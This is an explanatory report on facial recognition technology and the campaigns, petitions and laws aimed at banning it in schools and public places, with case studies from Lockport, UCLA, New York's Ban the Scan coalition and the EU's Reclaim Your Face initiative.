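# Campaigns to Ban Facial Recognition and Automated Exam Proctoring in Schools and Public Places

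## What facial recognition does, and what people propose to do about it

Facial recognition software measures how alike two images of faces are, to confirm or discover who a person is. Research began in the mid-1960s with Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues at Panoramic Research, a Californian firm. They had people mark features such as the eyes and mouth on each photograph by hand, and a computer then compared the distances between them. According to the US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the technology's large gains followed from work at Facebook in 2014, where researchers trained a neural network on roughly a thousand photographs each of 4,030 people.

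Police forces use facial recognition to search for suspects, schools use it to take attendance, and many people use it to unlock their phones. Since 2019, civil liberties groups, students and parents have campaigned to ban it in schools and public places. Since 2020, campaigners have also opposed automated exam proctoring, software that records test-takers and flags possible cheating. Police forces, security vendors and some lawmakers want to regulate facial recognition rather than ban it.

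### From a camera image to a reported match

At Colégio Estadual Professor Loureiro Fernandes, a public high school in the Brazilian state of Paraná, a teacher opens an app at the start of class and takes several photographs of the room. According to *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad* (Schmidt and Coelho, 2026), the pictures go to a cloud server, software compares the faces with a database, and the app returns a list of names within seconds. Students on the list are counted as present and everyone else as absent.

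To process one girl's face in that photograph, most systems would first detect the part of the image that contains it, then crop, straighten and shrink that part. The National Academies say the resulting image is usually between 112 × 112 and 256 × 256 pixels, which is too coarse to show skin pores. A neural network turns those pixels into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on photographs of thousands or millions of people, so that pictures of the same girl in sunlight and under a strip light yield similar templates, while pictures of different girls yield dissimilar ones. A template still carries personal information, because someone who obtains one can generally use it, with some difficulty, to reconstruct an image that resembles the original face.

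A comparator then computes a similarity score from the girl's new template and a stored one. The score is a single number, which is higher when the faces are more alike. Developers usually keep the method secret, but most treat each template as a point in a space of many dimensions and measure the distance or angle between the two.

No standard governs what facial recognition similarity scores mean, and some developers' scores run from 0 to 1 while others' run from 0 to 19,000. People often misread the scores as probabilities, but a score of 0.9 does not mean there is a 90 per cent chance that the two faces belong to one person. Low scores are also ambiguous, since a blurred photograph of the right person can score as badly as a sharp photograph of the wrong one.

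Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports that two templates match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which the system matches images of two different people, but it also makes the system miss more true matches. In its primer *How Does Facial Recognition Work?*, which the US Department of Homeland Security helped to fund, the Washington think tank CSIS describes the threshold as how operators trade one error against the other.

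One student at the Paraná school learned from her own app that the system had recorded her as absent while she sat in class. The detector may have missed her face, or her score may have fallen below the threshold, but the list of names doesn't show which. The state's education secretariat told Schmidt and Coelho that teachers check the list and can correct it.

### Verification, identification, detection and emotion recognition

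How facial recognition affects a person depends greatly on which faces the system compares. Verification, which engineers call one-to-one comparison, checks a face against one stored face to confirm a claimed identity, as when someone unlocks a phone. Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, gives examples in *Facial recognition*, its running list of cases in education. The Examinations Council of Zambia checks candidates' faces to stop people from sitting exams in someone else's name, and the University of Johannesburg had new students confirm their identity by face when they registered in 2024.

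Identification is one-to-many, meaning the system compares a face with many stored faces to find out who someone is. The person need not claim an identity or know about the search. Paraná's roll call works this way in more than 1,700 schools, and the state had it built to identify close to a million children a day. In public places, police usually search for people on a watchlist, a set of stored faces chosen in advance. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a recent trial.

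Face detection is only the first step of the process above. It establishes that a face is present but doesn't identify the person. Many phone cameras use it to set focus and exposure. A proctoring program needs only face detection to check whether anyone is sitting in front of the webcam.

Emotion recognition software classifies a single face, as happy or bored for instance, without comparing it with others, and can do so without identifying the person. CSIS puts it under "characterization", together with estimates of age and gender, and complains that many warnings about facial recognition are really about characterization. Some schools use cameras to gauge pupils' "engagement", and Privacy International's *Consent in Schools*, from December 2026, lists emotion recognition separately among the technologies entering classrooms. The equivalent in a shopping street would be an advertising screen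 that estimated whether passers-by were smiling.

Lawmakers have treated these functions differently. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 forbids emotion recognition in schools except for medical or safety reasons. It strictly regulates facial recognition in schools but does not prohibit it, and Schmidt and Coelho point out that it does not explicitly label attendance tools as high-risk. A proposal to "ban face scanning" could therefore mean a ban on any of the four functions.

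### Live and retrospective use

Identification can also be live or retrospective. Live facial recognition identifies people as they pass a camera. *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, published in December 2025 by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, credits it with 962 arrests by London's Metropolitan Police between September 2024 and September 2025. Retrospective facial recognition starts from a stored photograph or recording. Police use it after an incident, according to *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*, by the trade body techUK, and British forces used it after the summer disorder of 2024. In a third form, called operator-initiated, an officer photographs someone and runs the search on the spot. *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), by the civil liberties group Big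 Brother Watch, discusses each form separately and adds "inferential" technologies as another category that needs rules.

Hardly anyone who walks past a live camera is on the watchlist, so the operator needs a threshold high enough that almost no one triggers an alert. The National Academies give the example of a casino that screens its customers for known card sharps. Criminal investigators, by contrast, usually set no threshold. Their software ranks the most similar faces in the database, even if the person they want isn't in it, and a human reviewer has to decide whether any of them is that person.

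The success of such a search depends heavily on the picture. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, facial recognition failed to identify the attackers, although government databases held their photographs. The National Academies describe a test that repeated two searches with newer algorithms and a database of 12 million mugshots. Every algorithm tested found the convicted bomber from one image, and ten ranked him first. None of the 2023 algorithms found him from the other image, which was blurred, shadowed and taken from above.

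School systems can be hard to classify as live or retrospective. Paraná's roll call takes seconds, which makes it close to live, but the state keeps the images on its servers for a year, during which someone could search them if they had the authority.

### How far schools use it

The widest collection of school cases is a world map published in November 2026 by Privacy International, which campaigns against the technology in schools. On the page that introduces the map, *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, the group says it hopes the examples will help "build the case for stronger protections".

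Its largest example is the Indian state of Karnataka, where an attendance system was planned for more than 52,000 schools. The system also connects to a database that verifies who receives free midday meals. A teacher can record a class of 50 within a few seconds, according to Belur, in *AI-based facial recognition tech for govt school attendance in Karnataka*. Careers360's *Karnataka scraps facial recognition plan for govt school attendance* reports that in 2025 the state's education department denied any move to introduce the system in all government schools. The state launched it a year later. *Karnataka launches 'Nirantara' AI-based facial recognition attendance system for schools, PU colleges* (Sundararajan, 2026) reports that attendance by this method becomes compulsory in government and state-aided schools from the 2026–27 school year. By September 2026 a state minister was saying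 that government schools already used it, according to the Urdu-language news site Sahil Online.

Sources differ on the number of pupils in the Karnataka case. Privacy International's *Classrooms to be fitted with AI face-recognition to track student attendance* gives 525,000, while Careers360 gives 5.2 million in 52,686 schools. The higher figure is far more plausible, since the lower one would mean about ten pupils per school. The state government has promised to convert each image into a "non-reversible" code. That may be true of its design, but the National Academies found that templates are generally reversible, which is a reason to ask for proof.

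The other headline cases are smaller or older:

- In Texas, a school district put facial recognition on 32 entryways. Privacy International's *Facial recognition* list identifies it as Barbers Hill, from a report of October 2019, and describes a live system that can alert safety staff immediately.
- In Serbia, investigators found cameras capable of facial recognition in schools only by digging through procurement data. An entry from December 2021 may concern the same purchase: Serbian authorities bought 196 cameras from the Chinese maker Dahua for 30 schools in Kosovo. A capable camera is not proof that anyone has switched the function on.
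- In China, nearly 1,000 schools reportedly use the technology. The claim goes back to an article of March 2020 about a single supplier, Baidu Brain.
- In Russia, reports point to more than 60 institutions. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition in schools* had described dozens of Russian schools testing it in 2021.

The map shows known cases and does not measure prevalence. Privacy International notes that no systematic global record exists, and it asks readers to send in examples. A country with no entries may have no such cameras in its schools, or nobody may have looked for them. The entries cannot be added up, because some count schools that use a system, others count doors or cameras, and their source reports span at least seven years.

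Nobody knows how many of the world's schools use facial recognition, but local counts show that the technology is well past the pilot stage in some places. Schmidt and Coelho cite figures from the research organisation InternetLab showing that seven of Brazil's 27 states use it in schools. In Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, 109 schools have installed 218 facial recognition cameras, and 144 of those send their feeds to the police.

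### The range of proposals

Proposals range from banning a use, whatever its safeguards, to leaving it to general law. The University of Michigan's *Cameras in the Classroom* (2021), a study of facial recognition in schools, has separate headings for consent, data security and oversight policies, but this report groups them all as regulated use.

The strictest proposal is an outright ban. More than 200 organisations and individuals signed the open letter in *Ban Biometric Surveillance*, which the digital rights group Access Now drafted with Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and others. The signatories want to ban facial recognition and other remote biometric recognition that enables mass or discriminatory surveillance in publicly accessible spaces, whether governments or companies run it. They hold that "no technical or legal safeguards" could fully remove the threat. Their demand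 does not cover unlocking one's own phone. The American campaign Ban Facial Recognition opposes the technology in schools in any form, including for taking attendance. The UN Special Rapporteur on the right to education recommended in November 2024 that states ban it from educational institutions, and New York State has already banned it in schools.

A ban with exceptions forbids a use in general and lists the cases in which it stays lawful. The British civil liberties organisation Liberty comes closest to this position. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, its response to the Home Office consultation, advocates "a model inspired by the EU AI Act". That Act bars police from identifying people live in public places except for listed purposes, such as searching for a missing person.

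A moratorium is a ban that lasts until a stated date, or until a legislature or official lifts it. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, asks for something similar in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*. It wants the Home Office to halt its rollout of facial recognition "at the very least" until meaningful data protection safeguards are in place. This is a somewhat weaker demand than stopping the cameras already in use. Statewatch also warns against copying the EU's AI Act, whose safeguards it considers vague and easy to get around.

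A group's place on the scale can depend on the question it is asked. Liberty and Statewatch both signed Access Now's letter, but their submissions contain terms short of a full ban, probably because they were answering a government that had already said it would legislate.

Regulated use means allowing facial recognition under conditions such as warrants, accuracy tests, human review or consent. The Home Office now holds this position. Its 4 November announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use. The department published its full reply to the consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the same day.

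At the permissive end, a government adds no special rule and relies on existing laws. The Home Office maintained for years that a "comprehensive" legal framework was already in place, but by December 2025 it was calling the same laws a "patchwork" that did not give police enough confidence, according to Computer Weekly. Kava and Karunakaran note in *Explained*, their account of Delhi Police's surveillance network, that India has no dedicated law on facial recognition. Karnataka's schools are therefore scanning faces without one.

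## The petitions and campaigns for a ban

Many of the American campaigns for an outright ban originated with Fight for the Future, a digital rights group. In 2019 it launched Ban Facial Recognition, a campaign to persuade lawmakers to stop police and other government agencies from using the technology. More than 30 organisations, including Greenpeace and the Council on American-Islamic Relations, endorsed it. The group also began to press institutions that could refuse facial recognition without waiting for a law, starting with concert promoters.

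### Music festivals

In May 2018 Ticketmaster, which belongs to the promoter Live Nation, announced an investment in Blink Identity, a Texan facial recognition start-up. Ticketmaster told shareholders that fans would link a photograph to their digital ticket and "then just walk into the show", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Concert promoters step back from facial recognition tech, for now* (2019). AEG Presents, which runs the Coachella festival, changed its privacy policy in 2019 to say that it might collect facial images at its events. Ticketmaster had not yet deployed its system when Fortune (2019) covered the dispute that September.

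Fight for the Future asked dozens of festivals to pledge not to use facial recognition. Musicians such as Tom Morello of Rage Against the Machine condemned the technology on social media, and fans sent thousands of emails through the campaign's website, where a scorecard showed each festival's position. Live Nation replied that it had no plans to use facial recognition and, according to Inverse's *Anti-facial recognition tweets go out. Live Nation claims "misinformation."*, accused the campaigners of spreading false information. AEG declined to comment until activists began asking festival sponsors to pull out. Fight for the Future's *'Facial recognition at festivals is dead'* (2019) reports that within hours, AEG's chief operating officer for festivals emailed to say that AEG festivals did not use the technology and had no plans to.

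The campaign declared victory on 23 October 2019, when more than 40 events had said they had no plans to use facial recognition. Most of them weren't using it anyway. The organisers of the Summer Meltdown festival near Seattle told the campaigners they were "happily free of facial recognition technology", and South by Southwest and Lollapalooza confirmed that they didn't use it. Live Nation and AEG did change their positions, and the timing of AEG's email suggests that the pressure on sponsors worked, but neither company is known to have removed a working system. Live Nation also said that any future use would be "strictly opt-in", which Fight for the Future (2019) criticised at the time. The group estimated that it had cost vendors tens of millions of dollars but gave no calculation.

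Mary Haskett, Blink's chief executive, said the protesters had the wrong target. Her system would have let fans choose to send in a selfie for a shorter queue, and she said her company also opposed mass surveillance. Joey La Neve DeFrancesco, a guitarist who had played Coachella, answered that police would end up using such a system whatever its makers intended. Madison Square Garden in New York kept the facial recognition it was already using. In November 2021 the Consumer Federation of America (2021) and other groups were asking venues and promoters to refuse Amazon's palm scanners as well.

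### University campuses

On 14 January 2020, Fight for the Future took the same methods to universities with Students for Sensible Drug Policy, a student network that opposes drug enforcement laws. Fight for the Future's *Students & Activists Launch Nationwide Campaign to Stop Facial Recognition* announced a petition in which students, staff and alumni asked their administrators for "a complete ban on the non-personal use of facial recognition". Students would still be able to unlock their phones with their faces, since the ban would not cover personal use.

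The drug policy group wrote a toolkit for getting resolutions through student governments, and students at George Washington University and DePaul University began drafting their own resolutions. In February more than 40 organisations signed a supporting letter, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the conservative group FreedomWorks. The organisers called a day of action for 2 March, when students would deliver petitions and hold public meetings. The Boston Teachers Union declared its support that day and wanted the ban to cover schools too.

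Organisers also wrote to universities and published the answers on a scorecard of nearly 100 institutions. Fight for the Future's *More than 40 organizations stand with students and faculty against facial recognition* gives the results in mid-February:

- Dozens of universities, including MIT, Columbia and Cornell, said that they neither used facial recognition nor planned to.
- More than 30, including Harvard and Yale, had not replied after several attempts.
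- George Washington, Duke and American University gave vague answers that the organisers read as possible future use.
- The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Tufts either used the technology or planned to.

Two weeks later, in *College backlash against facial recognition technology grows*, Morris (2020) counted 45 colleges besides UCLA, now including Harvard, that had told the group they had no plans to use the technology. By September, the group claimed commitments from more than 60.

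The campaign's running total combines universities that say they have no plans to use facial recognition with those that commit never to use it, which is a stronger promise. Koenig (2020), in *New Advocacy Campaign Calls for Banning Facial Recognition on College Campuses*, called the effort "largely preemptive". Erica Darragh, a board member of Students for Sensible Drug Policy, agreed that very few campuses were using the technology and said the aim was to stop it from arriving "behind closed doors". She also hoped that campuses would build support for wider bans.

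The campaigns' deterrent effect is hard to measure because nobody knows which universities would have bought a system if students had not objected. The best evidence for it comes from Peter Trepp, president of the facial recognition company FaceFirst, who said he wasn't looking for customers in higher education because it was not worth the trouble (Times Higher Education, *US universities reject campus facial recognition systems*, 2020). He attributed this to "inflammatory misinformation" on campuses, but expected universities to become a large market once people had accepted the technology elsewhere.

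Two universities had tried facial recognition and stopped, but neither case is evidence that the campaign worked. Stanford had let food vendors offer it at ordering kiosks. The University of San Francisco had tested it for security and found that it "did not meet our needs". Accounts differ on whether that test took place in 2014, 2016 or 2018. The university told the campaigners that it had abandoned the programme in 2016, more than three years before their campaign began.

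Administrators at Oakland Community College, near Detroit, resisted the campaign by cancelling student events about facial recognition and blocking student government resolutions on banning it. After the ACLU intervened, the college allowed the events but kept blocking the resolutions.

### UCLA's reversal

UCLA did plan to use facial recognition before dropping the idea. In 2018 it started work on Policy 133, which would centralise campus policing data such as camera feeds, and it intended to add the technology. Morris reports that UCLA was about to become the first major US university to install facial recognition for large-scale public surveillance.

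Students objected to UCLA's facial recognition plan during a 30-day comment period in June 2019 and again at a town hall meeting in January 2020, according to Campus Safety's *UCLA Drops Plan to Use Facial Recognition Technology on Campus* (2020). Much of the opposition came from the Campus Safety Alliance, a coalition that included the Afrikan Student Union and the Muslim Student Association. Fight for the Future ran more than 400 photographs of UCLA athletes and staff through Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software, which wrongly matched 58 of them with police mugshots. The university dropped the plan hours after the group began working with a news outlet to release those results, according to Vending Times' *UCLA cancels plans for facial recognition* (2020).

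Michael Beck, an administrative vice chancellor, explained the decision in a letter to Fight for the Future, writing that the potential benefits were limited and "vastly outweighed by the concerns of the campus community". Coyle and Richardson's case study of resistance to face surveillance in schools, *Bottom-Up Biometric Regulation*, concludes that the national campaign "successfully forced" the reversal.

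Beck's letter is direct evidence that opposition on campus mattered, because he gives it as the reason. The evidence that the national campaign mattered is weaker, because students had been objecting for seven months before it began. The campaign may have prompted the final decision, but the evidence for that is the timing of the test results. According to Commercial Integrator's *UCLA Nixes Campus Use Of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), UCLA had not yet identified any specific software, which also made the plan fairly easy to drop.

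### Parents, pupils and the US Department of Education

The clearest link between a petition and a change in the law is in Lockport, a small city in western New York. In February 2018 Jim Shultz, a parent, read in the local newspaper, for which he wrote a column, that the school district planned to install facial recognition. He started a petition asking the district to pause the project and hold a public hearing, and more than a hundred residents signed it. The school board approved the contract anyway. Shultz then urged residents to vote down the school budget, but that effort also failed.

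He had more success outside the town. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) took up the case with letters and freedom of information requests, and the publicity reached Monica Wallace, who represented a neighbouring district in the State Assembly. She consulted the advocates on her draft and in March 2019 introduced a bill to suspend biometric technology in schools, which began the process that led to New York's ban. Coyle worked for the NYCLU and had written to the state about Lockport herself, so she took part in the events she describes. But she and Richardson support each step with dated columns, letters and board minutes, and most campaigns offer less evidence for their victories.

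Fight for the Future turned to schools in September 2020 with an open letter from parents to lawmakers and school administrators. More than 1,000 parents from all 50 states signed it in under a week, according to the group's *More than 1,000 Parents Sign Open Letter Calling for a Ban*. The parents warned of the psychological effects of constant surveillance and of what might happen if someone gained access to the data. They also expected the technology to worsen discrimination against girls, gender-nonconforming children and students of colour. New York's legislature had passed its moratorium earlier that summer, so the letter cannot have caused it. Because the letter had so many addressees, no single decision can show whether it worked.

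On 18 March 2024 the NOTICE Coalition (No Tech Criminalization in Education), made up of dozens of civil rights and education groups, asked the US Department of Education to bar schools from spending federal funds on surveillance technology, including facial recognition. *Civil Rights Groups Seek Federal Funding Ban on AI-Powered Surveillance Tools* (Langreo, 2024) reports that Clarence Okoh, one of the coalition's leaders, said schools had bought much of this equipment with pandemic relief funds and that vendors advertised federal grants to them. The coalition also wanted the department to find out how many schools used such tools and to help districts evaluate them.

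Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, considered the research and technical guidance vital, but she doubted that anyone could easily define the "police-surveillance technologies" that the coalition wanted to ban. Schools have a duty to supervise children, and she saw no settled line between supervising and surveilling them. Her objection applies more to the coalition's wider list than to facial recognition, which a lawmaker can define by what the software does.

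Students petitioned the same department six months later. Fight for the Future and Encode Justice, a youth organisation concerned with AI, held events in California, Georgia, New York and Washington on 27 and 28 September 2024, and campaigners delivered nearly 12,000 signatures to the department by hand. They called for a ban, but Fight for the Future's *Students Across the Country Call for a Back-to-School Ban on Facial Recognition* (2024) specifically asked the department for guidance advising schools to reject the technology. Action Network's petition *No Facial Recognition in School!* likewise asks the department to act "by issuing guidance". Schools could have ignored such advice. The students also asked state education agencies to go further and prohibit facial recognition immediately, as New York had done.

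The federal request relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, which the organisers said gave the department a responsibility to act. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### The UN recommendation and campaigns beyond the United States

The broadest official call for a ban in education came from the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to education, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. She made the recommendation, which does not bind any government, in a 2024 report on academic freedom. Privacy International dates the recommendation to November 2024, when the group publicised it, but the UN numbered the report among the papers for the Council's 56th session, held that summer.

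The UN Special Rapporteur on the right to education (2025) argued in a later text that people who know they are being watched become less willing to ask questions or look for information, while education depends on trust and independent thought. Better software would not resolve this objection, because it concerns the effect of surveillance on learning. On that ground she urged that "all facial recognition technologies be banned in education", with no exception for taking attendance or guarding doors.

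Privacy International had proposed in its submission to the Special Rapporteur that she call on states to ban facial recognition, and it later noted that her recommendation "followed" the submission. The submission may have influenced her, but other organisations also sent in contributions, and the sequence alone doesn't show whose argument persuaded her. In 2025, *PI's submission on the right to be safe in education* repeated the call for a ban and extended it to emotion recognition.

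Privacy International has also used the recommendation to press Brazil. Its *UN expert recommends ban on facial recognition in schools*, published in Portuguese as well as English, called the country "one of the world's worst offenders" and counted 1,667 schools with the technology in Paraná alone. By 2026 more than 1,700 schools in Paraná had it, so the recommendation had not reversed the rollout there.

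The November 2026 world map, which belongs to the EdTech needs Schooling campaign, is the newest part of this work. Campaigners in countries such as India and Brazil can cite the map, but Privacy International does not yet credit it with stopping any system.

### The open letter of 2021

The most ambitious demand is in Access Now's open letter, which covers public places everywhere. Access Now drafted it with Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the network European Digital Rights, India's Internet Freedom Foundation and the Brazilian consumer institute IDEC. It launched the letter on 7 June 2021 with more than 175 signatories.

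Statewatch published the full text as *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* (2021). The signatories object mainly to identification. They also object to verification where it creates large central databases that someone could reuse for another purpose, and to software that guesses gender or emotion, whose scientific basis they reject. The ban would cover systems that can single a person out in a crowd without learning their name, and even systems that process every image inside the camera. It would apply in publicly accessible spaces and in places "which people cannot avoid", including schools, workplaces, housing developments and stadiums.

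Campaigners reject safeguards for several reasons. Training facial recognition systems on more varied faces might reduce their errors for people with darker skin, but it would also "perfect them as instruments of surveillance". Campaigners think rules on how police may use a match come too late, because people who know a camera could identify them may already have stayed away from a protest. They also expect systems to spread beyond their stated purpose, known as function creep, and think no oversight could reliably prevent abuse.

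The signatories considered and rejected a moratorium. They accept that a pause would allow time to gather evidence and hold a public debate, but they say it is "already clear" that both would lead to support for a ban. Someone who wants a pause because it isn't clear whether a ban is justified has no reason to accept that claim.

Besides having cameras switched off, campaigners want governments to stop funding and buying facial recognition, courts to refuse it as criminal evidence, and police to lose access to data that private companies gather with it. They also ask companies to stop making the technology and workers to organise against it, and they want compensation for people it has harmed.

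No government has adopted the whole list. The letter has been more useful as a shared reference for campaigns with specific targets. Access Now linked it to India's Project Panoptic, Ban the Scan in New York and Reclaim Your Face in Europe. Statewatch's *EU: MEPs called upon to ban biometric mass surveillance* records that European campaigners cited the letter's 200 signatories when they wrote to members of the European Parliament in May 2022.

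### Reclaim Your Face in the European Union

Reclaim Your Face used a formal EU procedure, the European citizens' initiative. The European Commission (2021) registered the initiative on 7 January 2021. Its organisers wanted a law to "permanently end" indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted uses of biometric data that can lead to mass surveillance. A million signatures from EU citizens in at least seven member states would have required the Commission to respond within six months, according to Biometric Update, though not to propose the law.

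The initiative closed on 1 August 2022 with almost 80,000 signatures, about 8 per cent of what it needed. Nearly 30,000 came from Germany. Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) notes that only six of about 90 such initiatives had ever reached a million signatures, and that all six had used targeted advertising on social media. Reclaim Your Face had refused to do so because it also objected to tracking people for advertising. It relied on its partners' newsletters and on more than 80 trained volunteers, who collected signatures in streets and universities.

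The petition itself failed, but its organisers claim a good deal of political influence for their coalition of 76 organisations, and some of their examples concern real plans. In May 2021 the German city of Karlsruhe dropped a video system meant to detect conspicuous behaviour, after the local branch of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, complained. That September the Serbian government withdrew a draft law that would have legalised biometric video surveillance. Portugal withdrew a similar proposal after the coalition wrote to the main parties.

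These accounts come from the campaign itself, and in each case they mainly show that the protest came before the withdrawal. The Serbian group Share Foundation had been fighting Belgrade's cameras for two and a half years by then, so most of its effort preceded the EU-wide initiative. The group probably deserves more of the credit than the signature drive.

In Brussels the campaigners met the lawmakers negotiating the AI Act and sent them an open letter from 53 organisations. The European Parliament had called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in a non-binding vote in October 2021, and in May 2022 both of its lead negotiators said they supported a ban. The final Act allows exceptions for the police, which leave it well short of what the initiative had asked for.

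### Ban the Scan in New York

Amnesty International was using the name Ban the Scan by 2021. Its *Ban The Scan New York City* asked residents to demand that the City Council stop government agencies from using facial recognition. The present coalition began on 2 May 2024, when 21 groups launched a state campaign led by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York civil rights organisation, according to S.T.O.P.'s *21 Civil Rights Groups Launch NYS Campaign To Ban Facial Recognition* (2024). EPIC's *Sign-On Letter in Support of Facial Recognition Legislation* (2024) lists the four bills the groups wanted, one each for police, landlords, businesses open to the public, and schools.

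By November 2026 the coalition had grown to 27 organisations. Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State* lists four current state bills on the same subjects (Senate numbers S5609, S8223, S8004 and S9643) and two city bills, Int 0213-2026 on businesses open to the public and Int 0428-2026 on residential buildings. The site advertises seven bills but gives numbers for only these six.

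The state bills have moved slowly. A Senate committee advanced the police ban in May 2025, Biometric Update reported. In March 2026 the Senate advanced a different bill, which would set up a task force to study facial recognition and recommend policy but would not itself ban or restrict anything.

S.T.O.P. claims one success at state level, a provision in the 2024 budget that stops the city's transit authority from using facial recognition to catch fare evaders. Its *Council Members, Advocates Rally Against Facial Recognition Before City Council Considers Bans* (2026) describes the provision as a major win for Ban the Scan, but also says it became law shortly before the state campaign began. Earlier lobbying by the campaign's members may have helped, but the 2024 launch came too late to have contributed.

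The campaign has come closest to success in the City Council. Council member Shahana Hanif first introduced the bill covering businesses in 2023, after it emerged that James Dolan, who controls Madison Square Garden, was using facial recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing him. In one case, staff at Radio City Music Hall turned away a mother accompanying a Girl Scout troop because she worked for one of those firms. Dolan has defended the policy by saying that people don't have to welcome someone into their home if that person is suing them.

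Campaigners gained new arguments in 2026. In June hackers stole data from Madison Square Garden and, when the company did not pay a ransom, published 45 gigabytes of it, including facial recognition records. The breach affected up to 26 million visitors, according to *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026). The files included a three-page dossier on Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future. Campaigners also warned that immigration authorities could obtain shoppers' and tenants' face data, and the New York City chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America joined the effort partly for that reason. Hanif acknowledged that using leaked data to deport people was still theoretical.

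The coalition held a rally before a council hearing on 2 March and another outside Madison Square Garden on 14 August. By the August rally, the bill on businesses had 28 sponsors on the 51-member council, two more than Guerrero had reported eleven days earlier. Lane (2026) reports in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* that the city's commissioner for consumer protection spoke in favour of the bill. A spokesperson for the Garden replied that people had always recognised one another's faces and that this now happened electronically.

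New York tenants have already stopped some systems without a new law. Guerrero names three housing complexes where owners tried to install biometric entry and gave up after residents organised: Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, and Taino Towers and Knickerbocker Village in Manhattan. Like UCLA, these owners had a definite plan and faced opposition from people they dealt with every day. Dolan has resisted the same kind of publicity for more than three years, so campaigners are relying on the council to compel him.

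Mayor Zohran Mamdani endorsed the bill in an interview with *Wired*, and S.T.O.P. welcomed his endorsement on 5 November 2026. The bill also needs the support of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, who had not given it when the sponsors announced their majority in August. Later in November the council banned surveillance pricing, and S.T.O.P. responded by calling again for the ban on facial recognition.

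## How schools have been stopped from using facial recognition

New York was the first American state to ban facial recognition in schools. Lawmakers acted after the Lockport school district bought a system. The ban began as a temporary law and now depends on an official's order, but a pending bill would make it permanent. In Sweden, France and Britain, which had no specific ban, regulators and courts used general data protection law to stop individual schools from using facial recognition.

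### Lockport's cameras

In 2016 the Lockport City School District applied for money from the Smart Schools Bond Act, a state fund for school technology, to put facial recognition in all eight of its schools. The system cost about $1.4 million and had 300 cameras, according to *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings* (Foss, 2023). Its AEGIS software, from the Canadian company SN Technologies, compared every face in view with a watchlist of people the district considered a threat, and staff were supposed to check each reported match. TIME reports that Lockport officials wanted security officers to respond quickly if a sex offender or a disgruntled employee appeared.

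The state Education Department delayed Lockport's project over pupils' privacy, and in June 2019 it forbade Lockport to test the system. Lockport then rewrote its policy, promising that the system would create or keep "no student data". That November the department's chief privacy officer proposed further changes to the wording and wrote that, with those changes, the department's concerns about student data "appear to be addressed". Lockport activated the system on 2 January 2020. Parents later alleged that it had done so without making the changes.

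In June 2020, the NYCLU sued the department on behalf of two of those parents: Jim Shultz, whose petition had failed to stop the purchase, and Renee Cheatham. Their main argument was that keeping children off the watchlist did not keep them out of the search, because the software has to measure a child's face before it can tell whether the child is on the list. The NYCLU added that district policy allowed the system's data to be kept for at least 60 days.

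In *Shultz v New York State Educ. Dept* (2021), the Supreme Court, Albany County, a trial court, did not decide whether a school creates student data when it scans a pupil's face to look for a barred adult. New York had already suspended biometric technology in schools and Lockport had turned its system off, so the judge held that the parents had everything they had asked for and dismissed the suit as moot. The parents argued that data from nearly a year of scanning remained unprotected, but the judge answered that the department's letter had never approved the collection of student data.

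AEGIS also searched for guns, but it mistook broom handles for weapons. In emails that Vice obtained, SN Technologies told administrators that it was training the software to recognise broom handles, but the false gun alerts were continuing a month later. Shultz feared that armed police would respond to one. Auditors working for the district also found that SN Technologies had understated how much more often its algorithm misidentified Black people than white people. The company denied misleading anyone and said that a person had to verify every alert.

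### The moratorium and the state's report

The New York board that approves bond act spending stopped accepting plans with facial recognition in May 2020, according to Biometric Update. Governor Andrew Cuomo signed the moratorium on facial recognition in schools on 22 December. It affected Lockport's system and 11 other projects that the state had approved, according to the ACLU's *New York Creates First-in-the-Nation Moratorium on Facial Recognition in Schools* (2020). Lockport did not lose the money, because the state had already reimbursed the district.

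The moratorium covered every kind of biometric identification, including fingerprints, over the objections of the New York State School Boards Association. It was to last until 1 July 2022 or until the state's education commissioner authorised the technology, whichever came later. The commissioner could not do that until the state's Office of Information Technology Services had reported on twelve topics, including errors across racial and age groups, the sharing of data with police, and the cost of a breach. The report did not come out until 7 August 2023, which kept the moratorium in force for more than a year after the earliest date it could have ended.

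The office concluded that the risks of facial recognition in education "may outweigh the benefits", which is milder than the campaigners' demand for a ban. It wrote that safety concerns "could legitimize" facial recognition for visitors, though perhaps not for students. It saw a benefit in letting pupils unlock a tablet with their faces, especially young children who struggle with passwords. It thought local agencies should decide about such one-to-one uses. It was less worried about fingerprint readers, because a school can hardly take someone's fingerprint without the person noticing.

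For the report, the office surveyed every school administrator in the state, along with vendors and civil rights groups, and opened the survey to the public. Just under 1,000 people completed the whole survey, according to American School & University's *New York state report urges schools to use caution* (2023). Most respondents saw no benefit in biometric technology or thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Those who opposed it in all situations most often said schools had little need for it.

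These results can't show what New Yorkers in general think, because people chose whether to answer. Accounts of the survey also differ on whose views it captured. Newsday describes the respondents as mainly school representatives, while Biometric Update's *Support for biometrics soft in New York schools* describes a survey aimed mostly at parents.

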